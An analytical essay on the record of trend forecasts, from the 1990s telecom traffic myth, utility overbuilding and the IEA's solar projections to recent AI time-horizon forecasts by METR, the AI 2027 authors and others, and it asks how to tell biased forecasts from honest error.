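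The claim helped anyone who was selling capacity. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not keep up with demand. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network engineers' mailing list what they had believed at the time, and *off-topic* (Young 2010) quotes his summary of the answers. Newcomers had generally taken the claim seriously. Veterans at large companies had known by the late 1990s that it was false but had not said so in public, partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the claim was useful in budget fights.

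Odlyzko had seen this himself at AT&T, where managers were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. He convinced the managers that it only doubled. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so the company was gaining market share quickly, yet many of them seemed disappointed. The story that AT&T was falling behind had been a good way to get money from the corporation.

The exaggeration was large enough to make an absurd amount of building look prudent. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, gives the make-up of US long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. The internet was 10% of it and grew 100% a year, private data lines were 45% and grew 40%, and voice calls were 45% and grew 10%. Over the next four years total demand should therefore have multiplied by

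0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

Demand grew about fourfold. If internet traffic had grown tenfold every year, the first term would have been 0.10 × 10⁴, or 1,000. Network companies increased capacity about 500-fold in those four years, which was half of what they would have needed if the claim had been true but more than 100 times what they did need.

The overbuilding was only partly a mistake about demand. The length of fibre in the ground grew about fivefold, close to the growth in demand. New equipment that sent many colours of light down each fibre raised capacity by another factor of 100. A planner who missed that improvement would have built too much even with the right traffic forecast.

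TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes Odlyzko's estimate that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. A news article reposted as *This article is fascinating* reports that, after this spending, customers were using only 2.7% of the installed fibre, the price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65% in each of two years, and most long-haul carriers had filed for bankruptcy protection. UUNET's owner, WorldCom, was failing, with more than $7.4 billion of accounting irregularities.

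Global Crossing, one of the bankrupt companies, had used the correct growth rate for demand. Odlyzko (2023) points out in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that it laid undersea cables on the assumption that demand would double every year. It also assumed that rivals would struggle to get ships, permits and special fibre. They didn't, and many of them entered the business because they believed the higher figure. Expansion on land and some dubious accounting added to Global Crossing's troubles, but its correct forecast gave it little protection from competitors who had overestimated demand.

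### Power plants for a demand that never came

American electricity use grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, a rate that doubles use about every ten years. Most utilities planned by extending that trend. In their forecasts, they ignored economic growth and the price of electricity, which had been falling in real terms for 20 years.

*The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reports that electricity demand grew 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. A utility that extended the earlier 7.1% trend for ten years would have expected demand to grow by a factor of 1.99. At 2.6% a year it would have grown by a factor of 1.29, so the utility would have expected about 54% more demand than it got.

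Falling prices had driven the old trend in electricity demand, but real prices rose about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982, and this held down demand. Utilities probably made the problem worse by building plants to meet the forecast, because customers had to pay for those plants through higher prices, which reduced demand further.

Nuclear power suffered most. Utilities cancelled about 110 of the 246 gigawatts of reactors they had ordered. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had forecast that the country would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts by 2000. In 2000 the country had just under 100. Part of the reason was that the real cost of building a reactor had risen more than fivefold, but utilities could hardly have cancelled so many plants if there had been enough customers for the electricity.

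In June 1976 Donald Hodel, the head of the Bonneville Power Administration, which sells the Pacific Northwest's federal hydropower, used a forecast of electricity demand to pressure local utilities to help pay for two more nuclear plants. He warned that Bonneville might otherwise be unable to meet their needs by mid-1983. Dozens of them signed up. The Washington Public Power Supply System, which was building the plants, cancelled both in 1982 after huge cost overruns. According to the Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*, the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds the next year, the largest municipal default until then, after a court ruled that several of the utilities had no legal authority to repay them. Bondholders eventually got back about ten cents on the dollar. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's history of the region's power system lists management blunders and betrayal of public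 trust as causes alongside faulty forecasts.

### Half the grid for computers

In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills (full text in Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). Huber and Mills estimated that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move two megabytes of data. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* reproduces their larger estimate, that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 8% of American demand. Huber and Mills put the share at 13% when they included computers outside the network, and thought it "reasonable to project" that the digital economy would take half of the grid within ten years.

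The growth rate in this projection was modest. A share that rises from 13% to 50% in ten years grows about 14% a year, and many computer-related quantities grew faster than that in the 1990s. The weak point was the starting level. The projection started from 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year for 100 million devices, or 2,900 each, which means the average device drew 330 watts day and night. An ordinary desktop computer and its screen drew less than half that, and only while they were switched on.

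Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replaced the assumptions with measurements. Their 1999 memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight, which would lower the 8% to 1%. At the same 14% annual growth, 1% becomes about 4% in a decade. The actual share was not far from that. NASEO, the association of US state energy officials, compares the Forbes projection with a later estimate that data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010. That estimate leaves out computers in homes and offices, but they could not have used the other 48% that Forbes projected.

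Mills had written the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society, a group funded by an association of coal-burning electricity suppliers, and its conclusion that the digital economy needed more coal suited them. Among the critics, Amory Lovins had spent decades campaigning for energy efficiency, and the US Environmental Protection Agency paid for Koomey's longer rebuttal in 2000. Since both sides had a stake, the dispute has to be judged by the measurements, which were available seven months after the article, rather than by who funded whom.

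The claim spread anyway. In September 2000, Mills and Huber wrote in *Got a Computer?*, a Wall Street Journal article, that politicians were taking credit for digital prosperity while opposing the fuels and power plants it depended on. Later that month George W. Bush, then running for president, cited the 8% figure in a Michigan speech calling for more domestic drilling. Interactive Week also found the figure in investment banks' reports and natural gas companies' projections.

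It is harder to show that the figure changed a decision. Utility planners and regulators in the late 1990s expected a large rise in demand. Electrical Contractor's *Galloping Growth or Dot-Com Deja Vu* describes the oversupply and the downturn in the power industry that followed the dot-com crash of 2001. But planners and regulators had other reasons to expect growth, including a booming economy, and Huber and Mills were at most one influence among many.

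### Forecasts that kept levelling off

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich, oil-importing countries, has made the opposite mistake with solar power. Its yearly outlook includes scenarios for each source of energy, and for several years the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has drawn the solar scenarios on a single chart. Koomey writes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each edition on the chart starts from the latest figure for yearly installations and then keeps it constant. Installations grow, so the next year's edition starts higher and flattens again.

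The IEA's outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015. It added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). The 2018 outlook projected that yearly additions would fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Actual additions passed 400 gigawatts in 2023.

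The IEA's defence is that its main scenario is not a forecast. It works out where governments' current policies lead, and governments kept adopting new ones. That is a fair description of the method, but the IEA also publishes medium-term market reports, which do make forecasts, and these had the same fault. After the world added a record 153 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2015, the IEA forecast 148 for the next year, then 134, then 131, as Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* shows. New policies can't explain why a forecaster would repeatedly expect a decline straight after a record year.

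A journal study of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but its projections of solar power were far too low. Total demand changes slowly, so assuming that next year will be much like the last works well. Solar power was growing exponentially from a small base, so the same assumption repeatedly failed.

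Fossil fuel producers might have liked these numbers, but none of the critics' evidence shows that the producers influenced them. In 2020 the IEA revised its assumptions about the cost of financing solar projects, and its May 2021 forecast of that year's renewable additions was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made a year earlier, according to Carbon Brief's *Exceptional new normal* (2021).

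The harm these forecasts did is hard to estimate. Unused fibre-optic cable and half-built reactors can be counted, but nobody keeps a list of the gas and coal plants that governments approved because they expected solar power to stall. Solar got cheaper anyway, so the forecasts can't have done much to stop manufacturers from expanding.

The United Nations has made a similar error with birth rates. In countries where they were falling steadily, its demographers kept projecting that the fall would slow or stop, as a chart reprinted by Astral Codex Ten shows. They had some reason to, because birth rates in several European countries had recovered somewhat after reaching very low levels. But South Korea's continued down to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, about a third of the level that keeps a population stable. The optimistic projections did no obvious harm, though they made pension systems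 look healthier than they were by overstating the number of future taxpayers. South Korea's rate may now have stopped falling. If it has, the latest UN projection will look good, but that would be weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the UN has repeatedly predicted such a change.

### A trend that became a target

Moore's law, the other trend in the Commerce Department's report, is the usual example of an extrapolation that worked. In a 1965 article, Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild, noted that the number of components on a chip had doubled about every year since 1959. He extended the trend for ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. He had an interest in the forecast, since Fairchild sold chips and he argued in the article that they would soon be cheap enough to use everywhere.

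In the early 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association published a roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade, of what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve, and by when, for chips to keep up with Moore's law. Its tables covered up to 15 years ahead, with red cells marking requirements that no one yet knew how to meet. A company developing a machine to print finer patterns on silicon could therefore count on others to have the right chemicals and test equipment ready at the same time. Any chip maker that aimed lower expected to lose customers to competitors that didn't. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

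So the straight line after about 1992 is partly a record of firms meeting a schedule, and a backtest over those years would count the industry's planning as a success for extrapolation. The line does prove that the schedule was physically possible and that chip makers thought it worth the money, but not that it would have been straight without the plan or will stay straight when money runs short. Staying on it took steeply increasing effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling chip density had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry published its last international roadmap in 2016.

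The target also became a less reliable measure of how fast a computer would run a given program. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could run faster without overheating. After that, clock speeds hardly rose, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. The desktop computers that reached 100,000 million instructions a second did so by using four processors at once, which speeds up only programs that can divide their work. The trend on the chart continued, but the linking assumption that doubling the transistors doubles a computer's speed had largely failed.

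Belief in the forecast for chips could make it come true because the chip industry controlled what it was forecasting. Network companies could lay cables, but their customers decided how much traffic to send. Odlyzko's Swiss data include a good natural test of "build it and they will come". In December 1998 the Swiss network tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth of just under 100% a year. Later, larger upgrades did not change that growth rate either.

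AI companies can keep the curve for computing power rising for as long as somebody lends them the money, but they can't control what customers will pay for the results. US spending on building data centres reached $40.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025, more than four times the figure for early 2020. *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025) compares this spending with the fibre boom. Benchmarks are closer to the chip case, because companies can train their models on the kinds of task that a test contains. The harder they work to stay on the trend line in a chart such as METR's, the longer the trend is likely to hold, but the less it shows about tasks that no one is training for.

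### How to tell bias from honest error

In nearly all of these cases somebody gained from the number, but that alone doesn't make it dishonest. The people who have studied the question most closely looked at railways. Martin Wachs, an American scholar of urban planning, wrote several essays in the 1980s and 1990s on forecasting as a form of advocacy. A passenger forecast rests on dozens of assumptions about prices, jobs and where people will live. Nobody can check them before the decision, and the people choosing them usually work for an agency that wants the line built. The forecast looks technical whatever the motive behind it. Wachs interviewed planners, engineers and economists, and many told him they had reworked forecasts until their superiors were satisfied, whether or not they believed the new figures.

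Interviews can be unrepresentative, and people tend to blame their bosses. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl instead compared forecast and actual use for 210 transport projects, 27 of them railways, in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, and the average rail forecast was 106% above the actual number of passengers. Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20%, but the errors went in both directions.

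Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, but about 24 of 27 rail forecasts were too high. If forecasts were as likely to be too low as too high, a result that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 40,000 times. Honest forecasters should also improve as they gather data and develop better methods, but rail forecasts had not become more accurate in 30 years. Railways usually have to compete for special government grants, which gives their promoters a stronger motive to exaggerate than road builders have. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that deliberately slanted forecasts were among the most common explanations people gave for the rail errors.

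Part of the pattern must come from selection rather than dishonesty. Suppose two cities would each get 100 passengers on a new line, and two honest forecasters predict 80 and 120. If the government funds only the line with the higher forecast, the forecast for the railway that gets built will be too high. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could study only built projects, so their sample had this bias. But selection could produce an average overestimate of 106% only if honest errors were very large, and it doesn't explain what planners told Wachs.

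One-sided errors are therefore good evidence of a flawed method but weaker evidence of motive. The IEA's solar scenarios were too low in at least 15 editions in a row, a record as one-sided as any railway's forecasts, but a habit of conservative forecasting explains this without a client's influence. Successive editions share most of their assumptions, so their errors are closer to one repeated mistake than to 15 separate ones.

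Who lost money when a forecast failed can help show whether the forecasters believed it. American utilities earned regulated profits on what they built, which gave them a motive to forecast high, but they also bore much of the loss. Almost 80% of them had a bond rating of AA or better at the start of the 1970s, and fewer than a quarter did by the early 1980s. They had also lowered their demand forecasts every year since 1974. They seem to have believed their own trend line and given it up too slowly. Mills and Huber lost nothing when computers failed to use half the grid's electricity, and they kept making the claim after researchers had published measurements that contradicted it. That is consistent with advocacy, though they may have just been stubborn.

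Admissions are better evidence than any of this, but they are rare. There are some for the internet claim. In 2010, about ten years after the crash, engineers told Odlyzko that they had known the figure was wrong and had kept quiet.

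## How well have AI trend forecasts done so far?

We can now start checking the first dated forecasts of AI progress. AI test results have mostly exceeded forecasts that simply extended the trend and fallen short of forecasts that it would speed up sharply. Forecasts of what AI would do outside tests are harder to score because most of the data come from the AI companies.

### METR's line after twenty months

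When METR reported in March 2025 that AI time horizons were doubling about every seven months (Kwa et al., 2025), the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The table extends the trend from there at that pace and compares it with METR's later estimates for record-setting models.

| Model | Date | Horizon on the seven-month line | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
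| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 3.1 hours | 16 hours or more |
| Best models in METR's update | November 2026 | 6.6 hours | about a working week, as reported |

The line was too low every time, by a factor that grew from 1.6 to about six. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would have reached a working week in spring 2028, about a year and a half later than it did. The last row is the least reliable because it rests on a news report and a new set of tasks whose human completion times are mostly estimates.

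Kwa and colleagues' faster line, fitted only to models from 2024, would have given about 18 hours for November 2026, still less than half the reported figure.

Their one formal forecast, which is still unresolved, gave an 80% probability that a one-month horizon (167 hours) would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the best models are now at 40 hours and their horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 167 hours in mid-2027, a year before that range begins. The range did not allow for the trend changing, as it since has.

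### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

Cotra gave up on the January forecast of a 24-hour horizon (range 15 to 40) after seven weeks. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, so Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Of the 19 that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

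A working week is about 40 hours, which is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess. With less than a month of the year left, the January median looks too low by a factor of 1.7 and the March guess too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The January forecast, which Cotra called much too conservative, may therefore end up closer than the March one. Newer models or a different way of estimating the human times could still change that.

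METR's chart is also an imperfect standard for judging forecasts because, as METR warns, it is not a complete record of the most capable models. Its list of recent models without a measured horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Anyone forecasting the longest measured horizon is therefore partly predicting which models METR has time to test.

Cotra doubted that the measure would stay meaningful for month-long tasks. A month of software work usually breaks into pieces that several people can do at once, and METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task. There may therefore be few month-long tasks in METR's sense. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a whole team would take instead.

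### The plateau that did not come

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve that implied a ceiling of roughly three or four hours. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the day the preprint appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time".

The verdict is right but oversimplifies the timing a little. METR published its estimates for those two models on 20 February, so no comparison was possible until then. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was above the implied ceiling. There had also been a warning in December, before the preprint, when METR put Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, but the data that Ge and colleagues used ended with a model from the month before. The interval for that estimate was too wide to settle the question on its own.

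METR's original line did no better than the S-curve on Opus 4.6, for which it gives 2.6 hours. The two forecasts diverged later, when the line kept rising and the S-curve levelled off. The two-part version of the S-curve forecast flattened from about July, so it also gives only a few hours for November. Ge and colleagues were right in their main warning that the exponential forecast was fragile, but it turned out to be too low, whereas they had argued that it was too high.

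The forum post *METR time horizons* also forecast slower growth. In early 2026 it calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The reasoning is that a company can multiply a small budget quickly, but a large one can grow only about as fast as the company's total spending. The pace reported in November was still one doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the forecast allows for it to come in 2027.

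### People who expected a faster rise

In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the year's progress in a LessWrong post, ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. The best model's horizon was a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. The first model to reach eight hours was Opus 4.6, six months after his review.

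In hindsight, his fast scenario looks better than it did at the time. A six-month error is small on a curve like this, but in August 2025 it meant a shortfall of a factor of 3.5, and he reasonably treated that as evidence against the scenario.

AI experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, on subjects such as elections and wars. The tournament asked both groups about several AI benchmarks and whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Over four AI questions, the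 superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to what happened and the experts about 25%. The experts did better, but both groups forecast poorly, and the superforecasters' skill in other subjects did not carry over to AI.

### The AI 2027 scenario, graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. It contains dozens of checkable details about test scores, companies and governments. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, graded it again in its update for the second quarter of 2026 and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

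The project's milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The project expects it in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. The scenario places the milestone about 20 months after publication, which fits both dates, since 20 / 0.75 is about 27 months and 20 / 0.6 is about 33.

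The pace depends on which predictions go into the average. For this round the project removed older ones, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. That makes sense for measuring the current pace, but at least one of those predictions had been too high. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread where tdo (2025) collected early results for GPT-5, a commenter noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a standard software test by the end of August 2025. The best score had risen only from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, about half the expected gain.

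Another commenter in the thread found a larger forecasting error. One of the curves published with *AI 2027* had the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached only a little over an hour. Compared with the same METR data, this curve looked far too steep, whereas the seven-month line had looked too shallow.

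The scenario's predictions about the wider world had mixed results. The project thinks the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, and that Chinese companies are about as far behind as the scenario predicted. But the Chinese government does not appear to have consolidated the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. The project's biggest error was about public opinion. It predicted that AI would become much more prominent in a particular survey, but the survey showed no change. The project wonders whether it should have picked a better measure. That may be right, but a forecaster could give the same explanation after any wrong prediction.

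Progress toward the predicted effect of AI on research speed also lagged well behind progress toward the other predictions, partly because the project has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began.

### How the dates have moved since

The model behind *AI 2027* also contained mistakes. In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project paid the pseudonymous critic $500 for corrections. It said the main correction would have moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the response, had not fully trusted the model. Its median was December 2028, while Lifland's own was 2030, which Lifland now thinks looks more accurate.

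The project's newer method starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, estimated that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from mid-2026, that gives a date of spring 2028.

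| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | top of the range in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |

The forecast date moves by 20 months depending on which estimate one uses for how much AI helps programmers today. Those estimates differ by more than a factor of three, and this uncertainty matters as much as the growth rate.

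Kokotajlo found it encouraging that methods based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three. The project admits it may have subconsciously chosen inputs to fit its existing views. Its dates also now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they will not count as wrong if governments slow it down. That is fair, but it makes the dates harder to score.

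### Is AI doing the work that the forecasts promised?

Sceptics have also made bad forecasts about AI at work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin had been finishing a video on why experts expected powerful AI later than before, and he calls it perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

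In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026. It declared the target met that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), which defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is weak evidence of a forecast coming true, because OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements. The same report showed that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, though the definition allows for such help.

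In November 2026, Naam published the most direct attempt so far to check AI charts against real work. For the same model, Naam compares an extrapolated horizon on METR's scale with the length of task that the company's agents complete for its own staff, both at 80% success. METR has not tested many recent models, so Naam estimates their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the past relationship between the two measures. According to Faisal, the task length for company staff is about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI.

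Naam's ratios of 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI therefore correspond to benchmark-based horizons of about 6 and 9 hours. The curve in *AI 2027* gives ratios of 114 and 111. Naam also gets larger ratios, 177 and 133, by comparing the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model on the index on 1 September. Naam's smaller ratios are the fairer test because they compare each company's results with a forecast for its own model.

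### What the company data show

Google's figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's comes from a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results from November, which use an updated method and count only tasks completed without human help.

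| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough check on Naam's claim that the gap is widening. Fitting a logistic curve like METR's to the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, which would be one doubling every year and a half. The agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve, as it does on METR's own chart.

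The October figure of 16 minutes matches the one Faisal reports, although Naam may have reached it another way. I would not put much weight on it.

Two points determine a two-parameter curve, so no data are left to test the fit, and the 80% figure extrapolates the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. But the calculation shows that whether real work seems to be falling far behind the benchmarks depends largely on the success rate chosen.

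OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from March to October is not a clean measure of ability. The figures understate progress if researchers have delegated harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks agents are good at. A single horizon for "AI research" also averages over large differences between types of work. Between August and October, success rates ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

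### Could the gap be an artefact?

Naam answers three objections in an addendum. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong starting point. The index can't explain most of the gap. Going by the scores and horizons of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, about 3.8 points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. A ratio of 33 is therefore about five doublings, or 19 points, while the margin of error on a score is usually two or three points. METR's own numbers also support this, since 80% horizons are usually about a fifth of 50% horizons, and a fifth of a working week is eight hours.

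Another objection is that some tasks in real work are impossible, at least as the person has described them. This could matter a great deal at 80% success. If 15% of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible, an agent has to finish 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it has to finish all the rest, even when the tasks are very short. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its tests, so impossible tasks lower its horizons much less. The objection weakens the ratio as a measure of the agents' ability, but an employer would still have to deal with the failures.

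The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Claude may well do better on real work than its rivals' models, but outsiders cannot check. This objection limits what Naam can say about the whole industry but does not affect the ratios for OpenAI and Google.

METR and OpenAI may also differ in whose working time they estimate, and this difference may be larger than any of those above. METR's hours are for a skilled person new to the code, who may need 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. If the classifier estimates how long OpenAI's own researchers would need, a task it rates at 16 minutes might take between 80 minutes and almost five hours on METR's scale. That would cut the gap from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. OpenAI describes the estimates only as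 the time a person would take, so it isn't clear which kind of person they refer to.

Even so, the gap remains. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. The time a task takes may also be a poor guide to its difficulty in paid work. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a test OpenAI built from freelance software jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it, and METR's researcher did not know why.

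Coding agents can still have a large effect even if the tasks they complete reliably are short. In the November report, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff rather than lose coding agents. The question was hypothetical and people tend to like their tools, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents are only good for 16-minute tasks.

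### How much can two years of forecasts show?

| Forecast | Expected | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, line of March 2025 | 6.6 hours in November 2026 | about 40 hours |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | about 1 hour in February 2026 |
| ryan_greenblatt, fast scenario for 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | median of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November |
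| Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | a ceiling of 3 to 4 hours | passed within weeks |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | a decade before agents work | reversed in two months |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | a research intern by September 2026 | met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| *AI 2027*, all predictions | the scenario's pace | 70% to 90% of it, by its authors' grading |

The first five rows are closer to one test than to five, because they all concern METR's series over the same two years. Three of the forecasts were too low for the same reason, the faster growth that came with reasoning models. A forecaster who happened to expect that growth would have looked very skilled on every row.

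Overlapping forecasts create the same problem over time. Someone who makes a one-year forecast every month for three years has 36 results but only three separate years. Suppose this person's 80% intervals do contain the outcome 80% of the time. The chance that all three years fall inside the intervals is about half (0.8³ = 0.51). For an overconfident forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time, the chance is one in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). A perfect record over three years should therefore raise trust in a forecaster only a little.

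Forecasters have also recently been reacting to the same news. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people changed their forecast dates after METR's November report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project published an update, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If the true speedup is near the low end of METR's range, several of these forecasts will be wrong together.

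Agents are much less reliable on company work than on benchmarks, but whether test scores and real-world effects are growing at different rates depends on the effect. OpenAI's 80% horizon barely moved in 2026, its 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, and revenue grew faster than either. In July, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing 85-fold a year, a rate that would take it past the size of the world economy in early 2028. Nobody expects that, and the AI Futures Project, which takes revenue seriously as a measure, assumed that growth would slow to between five- and sevenfold a year.

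## Who has to justify their view when a trend is extended?

Nobody demands a reason from someone who predicts that Anthropic's revenue growth will slow, because the company cannot outgrow the world economy. AI time horizons have no such obvious limit, so people who extend the trend and people who doubt it each think the other side has the burden of proof.

In forecasting, a burden of proof amounts to a starting probability. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of someone who says their start-up will be the next Google. Almost no start-up ends up like Google, so the claim starts out very unlikely and needs strong evidence. The dispute over AI charts is largely about which starting probability to use.

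### The default of lasting as long again

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For example, a good engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and so roughly where the airspeed record would stop. When nobody understands the process, he falls back on Lindy's law, which holds that a thing will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. A visitor who knows nothing else about a geyser should expect another eruption fairly soon if a sign says it last erupted ten minutes ago, but should not expect one within the next hour if the sign says 100,000 years.

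The formula behind this assumes that the observer has arrived at a random point in the trend's life. Suppose the trend is T years old. It will end within the next t years only if it has already used up more than T/(T + t) of its total life. All points in its life are equally likely, so the probability of that is

1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. He concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some frightening level must either present a model of AI progress or explain why they reject this default.

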